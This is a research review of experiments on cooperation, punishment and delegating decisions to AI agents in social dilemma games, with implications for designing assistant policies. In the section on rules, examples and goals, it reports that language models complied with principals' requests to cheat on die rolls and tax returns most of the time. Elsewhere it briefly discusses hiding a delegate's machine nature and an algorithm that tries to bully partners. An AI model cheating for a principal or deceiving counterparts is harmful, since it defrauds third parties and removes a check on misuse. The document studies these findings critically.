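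### Sanctions that a group has chosen

People can also choose whether to be subject to punishment. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. After seeing what both groups earned, more people switched, and by the end over 90% were in the group with sanctions and contributing nearly everything. Principals could likewise choose between shared services with and without penalties, so that delegates would not fine people who never agreed to them.

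Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied a similar choice in their 1992 common-pool resource experiments. When players could fine one another but couldn't talk, the cost of the fines outweighed the benefit. Other groups could discuss the problem once and decide whether to adopt fines. Those that adopted them earned about 90% of the possible maximum after paying for the fines, while those that declined earned a little over half. There were only a handful of groups, and the ones that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative anyway. But the result fits well with the much larger 2025 experiment, where chat was also important.

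Ostrom also studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. These communities commonly used graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for people who persisted. In the four-player game, delegates could take 3 tokens for the first round of free-riding, 6 for the second and 12 from the third onwards. A person whose delegate failed once by accident would lose 3 tokens instead of 12. A deliberate free-rider would gain 9 tokens in the first round, 6 in the second and nothing after that, for a total of at most 15. The group accepts this weaker deterrence in exchange for smaller penalties for mistakes and a lower risk of revenge. As with reputations, this fails if a free-rider can start again under a new account.

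### Is costly punishment common outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that experimenters had concluded too much from these results. He accepted that the experiments show people are willing to pay to punish, but found little anthropological evidence that individuals in small societies maintain cooperation by taking on the burden of punishment alone. People in these societies gossip about, mock, avoid or exclude an offender, which is little burden to them, or they act together, which spreads the burden and makes revenge harder.

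One reply is that punishment will be rare wherever the threat of it works, as in the later rounds of a successful experiment. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any theory of punishment when few cases are observed. Field evidence of costly punishment organised by groups is a better reply. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that the Turkana, herders in East Africa with no central government, fined or beat men who had deserted or shown cowardice on cattle raids. The community first discussed the case, and men of the offender's own age group carried out the beating. This answers the claim that costly punishment does little outside the laboratory, but it supports Guala's point that people seldom leave such punishment to individuals.

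Software reduces some of the effort and risk that make individual punishment rare. A delegate can watch a shared battery all night and fine a neighbour in a fraction of a second without risking a beating. But retaliation becomes just as easy, and two delegates could fine each other hundreds of times before either principal noticed. A developer would therefore do well to copy the discussion and agreed limits that people use, as well as the penalty.

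### One setting for every country

A company might sell the same assistant worldwide and set it by default to spend 4 tokens to punish anyone who contributes nothing. If the group behaved like the students in Boston, others would probably join in, free-riders would soon contribute and the principal would recover the cost. If the group behaved like the students in Muscat or Athens, a punished free-rider might contribute no more than before and take revenge on the contributors. The principal would then pay for the punishment and also suffer part of the revenge.

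Nationality would be a poor basis for setting the level of punishment, because groups within a single city differed, users of an online service may come from many countries, and the data come from students who took part almost two decades ago. A delegate can learn more from how its own group reacts. It could start with a small fine that the group has agreed on, and stop fining if the free-rider doesn't contribute more or if contributors start to receive fines.

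The developer can set some rules for every delegate, such as never fining a person who contributed as much as its principal and never retaliating when its principal is fined. These rules would keep the delegate from joining in antisocial punishment or prolonging a feud. They wouldn't stop other people from punishing the principal, so where such punishment is common, the principal may be better off with a delegate that never punishes.

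## Experiments in which people hand the decision to a machine

A developer can let each principal choose a setting, such as the size of a fine. But principals may tell a delegate to do something they wouldn't do in person. Economists noticed this with human delegates well before people had AI assistants.

### Human intermediaries

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber let players choose an agent to do the dividing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), players tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, and recipients got less than when players divided the money themselves. Choosing a stingy agent spares a player from making the stingy division in person. In a similar game,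 Gawn and Innes found that just having the option to delegate made people less generous, because those who would have been generous in person could hide behind the delegate.

Bartling and Fischbacher added punishment. More people then delegated, since the punishment could fall on the delegate instead of on them. But the delegates tended to choose fairer divisions, and fair outcomes were about as common as without delegation. A software delegate has no money of its own to lose, so the threat of punishment would not lead to fairer choices unless the punishment reached the principal.

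Delegating to a person helped more when a group had to reach a target. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani found that delegation in such games raised contributions and helped groups coordinate.

### Deciding in advance

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran some of the first experiments on software delegates. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says they expected people to become more selfish when acting through software, as people often had when acting through human intermediaries.

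*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports an ultimatum game in which 197 people each had 20 lottery tickets and offered some of them to another player, who could refuse and leave both with nothing. Some participants made the offer directly, while others programmed a computer agent to make it, which meant little more than entering the number beforehand. To the researchers' surprise, those who programmed an agent offered more, an average of 7.2 tickets compared with 6.4 for those who played directly.

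The difference is small, and if programming had no effect, chance would produce one at least this large in about one of every 23 experiments. Fear of refusal doesn't seem to explain the difference. The averages include a second game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports no sign that the effect differed between the two games.

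Another 198 people received offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. People who decided directly accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who programmed an agent. De Melo and colleagues count a refusal as concern for fairness. The higher refusal rate also leaves principals with about 1 ticket on average instead of 1.6. Refusing in the ultimatum game is a form of punishment in which the responder gives up only 2 tickets to take 18 from the proposer. In a bargaining task against a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, people who acted through agents were also less likely to reach a deal. So programming an agent seems to make people more generous when they move first and less forgiving when someone else has been unfair.

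People who program agents may refuse unfair offers more often mainly because they decide in advance, not because a machine acts for them. In a further experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked some participants to use the strategy method, deciding in advance how they would respond to every possible offer, with no agent involved. Like the participants who programmed agents, they refused unfair offers more often than people who decided on the spot. De Melo and colleagues favour the explanation that people who have to think about every case at once rely on social norms to keep their answers consistent. The effect doesn't appear in every game. Brandts and Charness found no difference between the two ways of deciding in a prisoner's dilemma, and Fischbacher and Gächter's participants gave more in live play than their own tables implied.

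The same experiments also suggest a disadvantage of sending an agent. Participants offered 7.3 tickets to a person but only 6.3 to an agent, although they believed that another participant would get the agent's tickets. If both sides used agents, this would roughly cancel the extra generosity. Telling people that an agent represents a person probably helps. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that participants showed more concern for a machine partner, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive its earnings.

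The counterparts in the ticket games were scripts, so these games can't show what happens when programmed agents meet one another. The team's next study, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), studied groups. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first of the study's five experiments, in which 96 people in groups of four decided over ten rounds whether to run a car's air conditioning, which is pleasant for the passenger but bad for the environment. People who programmed a self-driving car in advance turned the air conditioning off more often than people who drove themselves, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

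Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises the other four experiments. Programming a car made the immediate selfish reward less important to people. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it appeared in an abstract game without cars. Participants also changed their programs in response to how their counterparts behaved. A principal who does that is a kind of conditional cooperator even if the program is unconditional, though they can't respond until they next look at the settings. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* likewise reports more cooperation when people program a vehicle than when they interact directly.

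Some older studies suggest the opposite. De Melo and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Barbara Grosz's group, people negotiated harder through a representative than in person. In the other, by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, participants wrote programs that behaved more like the rational player of game theory than the participants themselves did. Other researchers found no difference.

### The rules people choose

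Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested whether people would choose a conditional cooperator as their delegate. They used the six-player collective-risk dilemma described earlier, with its target of 120 units and the risk set at 90%.

In one version, 90 people each chose among five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three agents contributed the same amount every round, one 0 units, one 2 and one 4. A reciprocal agent contributed only if the other five players had together contributed at least 10 units in the previous round, and a compensating agent contributed only if they had contributed 10 or less. More people chose the reciprocal agent or the one that always contributed 4 than a model based on earlier human play predicted, and fewer chose the one that never contributed.

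In another version, 48 people configured an agent themselves. They set its first contribution, a threshold, and what it would contribute when the others' total was above, at or below the threshold. This allowed 810 combinations, which fell into a few types.

| Rule | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Compensating: give more when the others give less | 41% |
| Always give 2 units | 31% |
| Reciprocal: give more when the others give more | 10% |
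| Never give | 8% |
| Other | 9% |

The most popular rule, compensating, is the reverse of conditional cooperation, but it isn't necessarily generous. Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard it as mostly selfish, because people who compensate wait to see what others will pay and then add no more than the target requires. They want future work to promote reciprocal rules instead.

That advice looks doubtful for this game. Suppose five reciprocal delegates each start by contributing 2 units and are grouped with one that never contributes. In the second round each of the five stops, because the others put in only 8 units in the first. The group misses the target by 110 units, and each of the five principals keeps 3.8 units on average.

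Compensating has problems too. Suppose a group has one free-rider, four delegates that always give 2 units, and a compensator that starts with 4 and gives 4 whenever the others' last total was below 10. The group would collect 12 units a round and reach the target exactly. The free-rider's principal would keep all 40 of their units, the fixed contributors' principals would keep 20 each, and the compensator's principal would keep nothing.

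Six compensators that each start with 2 units do worse still. In the first round the others' total is 10, which isn't below the threshold, so all six give nothing in the second. In the third round each gives 4 because the others gave nothing, and in the fourth each gives nothing because the others gave 20. This pattern repeats, and the group ends with 108 units, missing the target of 120. If a developer made this rule the default, any group made up only of the assistant's customers would get the same result. Six delegates that always give 2 would reach the target, but replacing one of them with a free-rider would leave the group 20 units short.

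In a later experiment, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025) gave people a much more detailed form for programming their agents. It resembled the contribution table of the public goods experiments, but had a second table that the agent would switch to once the pot reached an amount the participant had chosen. Of the 284 people who delegated, only 16 programmed an agent that ignored what the others did. Yet most of the agents contributed at a nearly constant rate during play, so someone who saw only the contributions could easily have mistaken the conditional agents for unconditional ones.

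### Success, waste and inequality

In the 2022 experiment, 8 of 12 groups (67%) reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 (87%) when they used ready-made agents and 7 of 8 (88%) when they configured the agents themselves. If groups collected about 120 units whether or not they succeeded, principals kept an average of about 14 units by playing and nearly 18 by delegating. But with so few groups, even when the two kinds of delegation are pooled, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in five if delegation made no difference.

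Terrucha and colleagues put 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, and each group had to pay in 80 within ten rounds to avoid a 50% risk of losing whatever was left. A player who pays a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20, which is also the average for a player in a group that pays nothing. The worst result is to narrowly miss the target. If a group pays in 78 coins, its members keep about 10 each on average, half of what they would have kept by paying nothing.

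Among groups whose members could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 coins each per round, those that delegated contributed significantly more than those that played in person. The delegating groups contributed 92 coins on average in the first game, well above the target, and 80 in a surprise second game. But they did not reach the target significantly more often.

Other groups could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4. Of these, 91% of those that played in person reached the target in each game, compared with roughly half of those that delegated. The average amount paid in did not differ significantly between the two. If it was close to 80 either way, people kept about 19 coins each by playing and 15 by delegating. Across both conditions, 37 of the 44 groups that played in person succeeded in the first game, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The larger experiment therefore contradicts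 the smaller one on how delegating affects success, though the two also differed in group size and risk.

Terrucha and colleagues describe the delegates as accurate but imprecise, because the groups' totals scattered widely around the target. The accuracy is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the possible amounts average 2 coins, the fair share. People who filled in the form at random would have produced groups that averaged about 80 coins and succeeded about half the time. Participants weren't simply guessing, since they had passed a comprehension test and they corrected their programs between the games. But the form limited what they could program. A person who sees in round eight that the group is 30 coins short can work out that each of the four players must pay 2.5 a round from then on, whereas the programmed agents could respond only to the previous round and to a single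 switching point. A language model could do that arithmetic easily, so the lower success rate may not carry over to today's agents.

Delegation also made earnings more unequal within groups in both experiments, which is harder to blame on the tool. People who play in person can cut back when they notice they are paying more than the others, but a delegate with a generous table keeps paying. Most of the 2022 participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, despite their groups' success. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests the inequality as a reason, while Fernández Domingos and colleagues suspect that people dislike giving up control. More of those who had configured their own agent were willing to delegate again, which better fits a dislike of giving up control.

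The best argument for delegation in the 2025 experiment is how people who delegated responded to failure. Among groups that played in person, those that had missed the target contributed less in the second game than those that had reached it. People in failed groups that delegated raised their contributions. They had seen one another's programs between the games, and Terrucha and colleagues suggest that this could help people treat a low contribution as a mistake instead of an insult. However, only seven of the groups that played in person had failed. Also, at a 50% risk, giving up costs a group nothing on average, so persisting wasn't clearly better for the principals.

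### Rules, examples and goals

In all these experiments people had to specify what the delegate would do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with less explicit ways of giving instructions. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35 and the highest total they could report was 60, so lying could earn them at most 25 cents extra. The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

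| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people have to admit to themselves. A participant who cheats with rules has to enter that a 2 counts as a 6, while one who turns a dial towards profit asks for the same thing without spelling it out.

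Part of the drop to 15% could come from the number of dishonest options on offer. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Choosing at random among the three sets of examples would give 33%. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the amounts reported instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

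People who wrote instructions in ordinary language behaved more like those who wrote rules. In a study with 390 principals, about 25% of instructions asked for cheating according to the principals who wrote them, and 40% according to independent raters, so some of the wording was open to interpretation. The principals didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But in a similar study about declaring income for tax, principals intended machines to declare slightly less of the income (83%) than people (85%).

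Human and machine delegates differed much more in how they responded than in the instructions they received. When principals asked for outright cheating, human delegates complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models from 2023 and 2024 complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax-return task. A human delegate's conscience is thus a second check on what the principal wants, and these models mostly did not provide that check.

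None of these people were sharing a resource, and Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks had no social element, such as a chance to collude. Lying about a die roll is different from free-riding, but the two can overlap. In the tax study, for example, evasion reduced a donation to the Red Cross. An agent that marks every request to a rate-limited service as urgent is both lying and taking more than its share.

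### What could explain the differences

Planning ahead can't be enough to make people behave better. Participants who wrote rules for reporting die rolls also decided in advance and had to consider every case, yet they cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps planning leads people to whatever standard the task suggests. That standard is an equal split when there are 20 tickets to divide, but it is less clear when the only loser is the experimenter.

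Commitment is a popular explanation of the cooperative results. In theory, though, a delegate works as a binding commitment only if the other players can see it, and the 2022 participants chose their agents without seeing anyone else's. Commitment could have helped them only by keeping them from reacting later, such as by stopping their payments in round five because someone else had paid nothing. Even that isn't always needed, because people in the car experiments cooperated more although they could reprogram during the game. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) describes a model by Terrucha and colleagues which suggests that delegating has another advantage, because choosing the wrong delegate does less harm than making mistakes in play. In the 2025 experiment, however, which had five possible amounts, people who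 played in person were more reliable.

The part of a decision that the machine takes over may also matter. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), 300 people drove remote-controlled cars in pairs and had to get past each other. Automatic braking made them give way more, but Shirado and colleagues found that habits of reciprocity could collapse when drivers were able to leave the coordination itself to the machine. Two neighbours who have always taken turns might stop doing so once their assistants handle the battery.

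Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found in 2022 that delegating to a machine helped people avoid punishment more than delegating to a person did. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let observers pay to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. Observers held people more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a person, but punished them equally. Someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, which may be why advice offered less protection than delegation. In the die experiments nobody could punish the participants, so if blame mattered, it was self-blame.

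The clearest evidence that the effect of delegation depends on the game comes from the first results of a study by Terrucha and Köbis, published by RC Trust (2026), a German research centre. They plan to include 3,200 participants, who play four games either themselves or through several kinds of AI agent. Delegation increased giving in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three: the prisoner's dilemma; the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner also cooperates; and the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner doesn't.

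None of three possible explanations fits the results of all four games. If delegation simply made people selfish, they should have given less in the dictator game, and if planning ahead simply made them generous, they should have cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. If people expect less from a partner when machines are involved, that would reduce cooperation in the stag hunt and not change giving in the dictator game, but it would give players more reason to cooperate in the snowdrift game, because they would expect the partner to defect. The announcement gives no effect sizes, and some of the differences may be small.

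Terrucha and Köbis also found that people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing in person. This could reduce any early gain in cooperation over time. If a free-riding delegate earns 44 tokens and a contributing one earns 24, principals who choose by results will switch to free-riding delegates, and developers who want to keep their customers may offer them.

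### Instructions to today's agents

People mostly instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, so the closest match among these experiments is the one in which about a quarter of instructions asked for cheating. But the dishonesty in that task was unusually obvious. Participants could earn more only by misreporting, so those who wanted more money had to ask for something close to a lie. A user of a shared online service can write "finish this as fast as you can" without thinking about other users at all. Although that instruction is in ordinary language, it works like the dial, because it sets a goal and leaves the agent to decide how to treat everyone else.

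An assistant that learns from its principal's past choices is closer to the program trained on examples. Many people will simply choose a product without giving it instructions about sharing. In another of Köbis and colleagues' studies, principals who could pick an agent by its record of past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This resembles Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's result, with software in place of the stingy agent.

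The forms and tables that produced the most cooperative results resemble a settings page more than a conversation. A developer could make the conversation more explicit by having the assistant ask a question before it first uses a shared resource, such as whether it should still hold back if most others don't. The principal then has to choose a rule, and can't get free-riding merely by asking for speed. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. They also recommend always giving people the option not to delegate, which 74% of participants in their language studies preferred for the future. Not delegating is hardly practical on a busy rate-limited service.

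## Experiments in groups that mix people and artificial players

A principal who chooses a cooperative policy usually hopes that other people will cooperate in return. But researchers have often found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human, a difference they call the machine penalty. A policy that works between people could therefore fail when a delegate follows it and the other people know or suspect that they are dealing with a machine.

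### One machine among three people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) compared the three basic policies in a public goods game. Each group of three people and one bot (a simple program) played ten rounds. Every player received 100 tokens a round, and each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player. The bot either contributed all 100 tokens every round, matched the group's average contribution from the previous round, or contributed nothing. Participants didn't know which rule it followed. About half of them believed the fourth player was another person, and the rest knew it was an AI. After each round they saw the group's total contribution, but not what each player had given.

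The final sample had 236 participants. In every condition, they gave about 40 to 50 tokens on average at the start and about 30 to 40 at the end. People gave slightly more in groups with the bot that always contributed, but the differences between bots weren't statistically significant. Mutzner and colleagues rank giving in the groups with a free-riding bot in the middle in one passage and lowest in another, so the gaps can't have been large.

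The AI label made no detectable difference either. Average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens, and a true difference of more than 4 tokens in either direction is unlikely. Forty-four participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

If the bot had represented someone, its policy would have greatly affected that person's earnings. The table shows earnings per round, assuming each of the three people gives 40 tokens whatever the bot does, which is close to what happened.

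| Bot's contribution | Bot's principal | Each of the three people | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.5 | 142.5 | 510 |
| 40 (matching) | 120 | 120 | 480 |
| 0 | 145 | 105 | 460 |

The bot that always contributes would have earned as much as the free-riding bot only if the three people had each given about 96 tokens instead of 40. The matching bot would have earned as much only if everyone had given 90. Responses that large would have been obvious even in a small experiment.

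The study could have missed smaller responses. The 236 people formed only about 80 groups, or 13 for each combination of policy and label, and the main analysis doesn't account for group members' influence on one another. It also compares the bots while holding constant what the others gave in the previous round, so it misses any effect a bot has by changing the total. Participants gave about 0.14 tokens more for each additional token the others had given. If that figure refers to the others' average, replacing a free-riding bot with one that gives everything would eventually raise each person's contribution by about 7 tokens. The bot's principal would then get back about 8 of the 62.5 tokens given up.

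A single matching bot also gives people little reason to contribute more. If a person adds one token, the bot adds at most a third of a token in the next round, which returns an eighth of a token to that person. Because participants saw only totals, they couldn't tell whether the bot had caused a good or bad result. Users of an anonymous online service couldn't tell either, but neighbours who can look up each household's payments into a shared battery may respond more strongly to what a delegate does.

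### Exploiting a cooperative machine

The machine penalty often appears in two-player games, where each player can work out exactly what the other did. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 604 people in the United States with 600 in Japan. About two-thirds of them played a trust game once. The first player can end the game immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either to give both players 70 points or to take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The researchers programmed the AI players to cooperate as often as human players had.

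The last column of the table is the average that a first player would earn by trusting these second players.

| Second players | First player | Share who cooperated after being trusted | Average earnings from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Person | 75% | 52.5 |
| United States | AI | 34% | 23.8 |
| Japan | Person | 66% | 46.2 |
| Japan | AI | 56% | 39.2 |

A delegate that trusted these American strangers would have earned its principal less than the 30 points it could have had for certain, while trusting was clearly worthwhile in Japan. The American second players knew that the AI had already cooperated, so those who defected weren't protecting themselves against an AI they expected to defect. Americans who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 49% of the Americans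 cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI, whereas about 40% of the Japanese participants cooperated with either.

However, nationality doesn't reliably predict whether people cooperate less with machines. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019), 945 people in the same two countries played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Their partner was always a program that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat, but some participants believed it was a person. When the partner's animated face looked foreign, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed person and 34% with a supposed machine, so reciprocating was not enough to remove the gap. The gap didn't differ detectably between the countries. It disappeared when the face seemed to come from the participant's own culture, or when it showed joy after mutual cooperation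 and regret after exploiting the participant.

Developers could also avoid the penalty by hiding that a delegate is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots drew more cooperation than people did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots. Hiding that the delegate is a machine might earn the principal more, but the people it deals with would have good reason to object.

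### Who receives the machine's earnings

Taking points from a machine may seem harmless if nobody loses them. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that people think bots are programmed to behave as if they wanted money but don't actually want it. Karpus and colleagues told participants about the points the AI could earn, but their description of the AI didn't mention a person who would receive them. Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 likewise didn't explain what would happen to the machine's earnings. But when an AI agent represents someone, anything another player takes from it is a loss to that person.

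Their own experiment varied only this feature. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the participant. In some versions, the partner had first made a move that helped or hurt the participant. The table shows how often participants chose the option that was worse for them.

| Partner | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
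| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9% |

When participants were told that another participant would receive the machine's earnings, the gap between how they treated machines and people was nearly two-thirds smaller than when they were told nothing. Participants who were earning more than the other player would give up about £0.53 to increase another person's earnings by £1, and about £0.31 if a machine played and a person received its earnings. If no person benefited, they would give up almost nothing and did not reciprocate. A delegate that cooperates first depends on the other player reciprocating.

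If people don't know who benefits, they may believe whatever makes it easier to be selfish. Among participants who received no information about the machine's earnings, 42% thought that nobody would get the money, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make. A delegate that announced whom it acts for would make such beliefs harder to hold. But the experiment involved only pairs, and participants could trust what the researchers told them. If any program could claim to represent someone, people might stop believing the claim.

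### Fair, generous and learning partners

People cooperate with some machines as much as they do with other people, even when the machine has no known beneficiary. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with people and others with GPT-4, a language model, which the researchers instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair version was told to balance its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

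Half the students knew from the start whether their partners were people or machines. In this half, students cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones. The cooperative agents reliably kept their promises to cooperate, while the fair ones occasionally broke theirs, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Some students who played with cooperative agents expected their fellow students to return the cooperation, while others expected them to exploit it.

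Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner that is willing to cooperate but not unconditionally. That is plausible, but the three kinds of agent differed in many ways, including what they wrote, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this difference. The fair agents also weren't conditional cooperators in the usual sense. Both players chose at the same time and never met again, so an agent could respond to its partner's promises but not to its partner's choice.

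The fair agent would have been better for a principal than the cooperative one, because partners cooperated with it more often and its occasional defections earned extra points. It may not have been better than the selfish agent, because among strangers who meet once, the agent that partners cooperate with most often does not necessarily earn the most. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a delegate that always cooperates earns 2.4 points a round if 80% of its partners cooperate. A delegate that always defects earns more than this if over 35% of its partners cooperate.

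Generosity has more time to benefit a player when the same two players keep meeting. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, had 321 people play 20 rounds against either a generous or an extortionate program. The generous program always cooperated after its partner had cooperated. When its partner defected while it cooperated, it still cooperated in the next round 18% of the time. The extortionate program never cooperated after its partner had defected, and it cooperated only 69% of the time after mutual cooperation. People's cooperation rate was about 31 percentage points higher with the generous program.

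For illustration, suppose people cooperated 66% of the time with the generous program and 35% with the extortionate one, regardless of what happened in the previous round. With the experiment's payoffs, both players would do better under the generous program. Its principal would earn about 4.4 points a round, compared with about 4.1 for the extortionate program's principal, and the partner would earn about 4.8 instead of 3.4. The participants believed they were playing with another person, so a delegate that people know to be a machine might gain less from being generous.

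A delegate could also change its policy as it learns about its partner. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across many kinds of two-player game. A version of generous tit-for-tat did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the full set of games. The most successful algorithm, S++, switched between strategies according to how much each could be expected to earn.

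S++ reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people often failed to cooperate with one another too. Crandall and colleagues then enabled the program to send and understand simple messages from a fixed list. In the final study, 66 volunteers played without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program. The program usually did what it had proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once both players had settled into it. Many people broke promises or defected after a run of cooperation, which almost always lowered their own earnings.

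This program is loyal to partners who stand up to it, but it isn't generous. In one of the researchers' examples, it first tries to bully its partner and cooperates fairly only when that fails. A delegate like this could serve its principal well while exploiting people who cooperate unconditionally. Measuring how often it cooperates with a typical partner would not reveal this, so a developer would also need to test it with partners who never retaliate.

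### When several of the others may use AI

People may also cooperate less when others might be using AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people in Bonn played the four-player public goods game once, with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. Among participants who weren't allowed to use AI themselves, the 81 who knew that nobody in their group could use it contributed 9.5 tokens on average, while the 80 who knew that some of the others might consult it contributed 7.4. If all four members of a group cut their contributions by that much, each would earn about 1.3 tokens less.

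If the possibility of AI use had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 4% of the time, and a difference at least this large in either direction about 8% of the time, so the evidence is modest. The share of conditional cooperators was similar in both conditions (73% and 80%), but those who knew that others might use AI matched contributions less closely. They believed others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate (6.6 tokens instead of 8.6), though they didn't expect the others to give much less.

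Those fears could be justified for some assistants. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each how much to contribute. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing all 20 tokens in 54.

The number of machines in a group may help explain why the possibility of AI advice lowered contributions in Bonn, while an AI player made no difference in Mutzner and colleagues' groups. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 2,000 people in groups of four over 20 rounds. All the players were people, but the researchers told some of them that one or more of their partners were machines. People who thought all three partners were machines contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round. In a smaller exploratory comparison,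 those who thought only one or two were machines contributed as much as people who thought their group was entirely human. In Bonn, any of the other three players might have been using AI. The Bonn experiment also differed in that participants played only once and people still made the final decisions.

If the number of machines does matter, the penalty could grow as more people use delegates. A cooperative policy that works when only one household in a building has a delegate might work less well when they all do.

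### Simulated groups with many machines

More machines could also strengthen the incentive to cooperate, if the machines reciprocate. Hintze and Adami studied this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), using a computer simulation without human participants. Simulated players contributed with a certain probability, and those who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. Hintze and Adami then replaced some of each player's partners with artificial agents.

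Agents that always contributed raised the total but gave the simulated players no additional reason to contribute. Agents that copied the player's own choice did. In a group of n players, contributing pays if the pot multiplies contributions by at least

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ is the share of the other players who are copying agents. Without such agents, the pot in a group of four would have to multiply contributions by 4. With the multiplier of 1.6 used earlier, contributing pays once half of the other players are copying agents. The reason is simple. A token returns 0.4 to the player who contributes it, and each agent that follows adds another 0.4. With an average of 1.5 such agents, the player gets the whole token back.

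This would be hard for real delegates to reproduce. The simulated agents copied a player's choice within the same round, while delegates in an ordinary public goods game can respond only in the next round. Each simulated agent also copied only one player. If one person in a group contributes and another doesn't, a delegate can't copy both, and if it matches their average, each person has less influence over it. The model also includes no principals who would pay for the agents' contributions.

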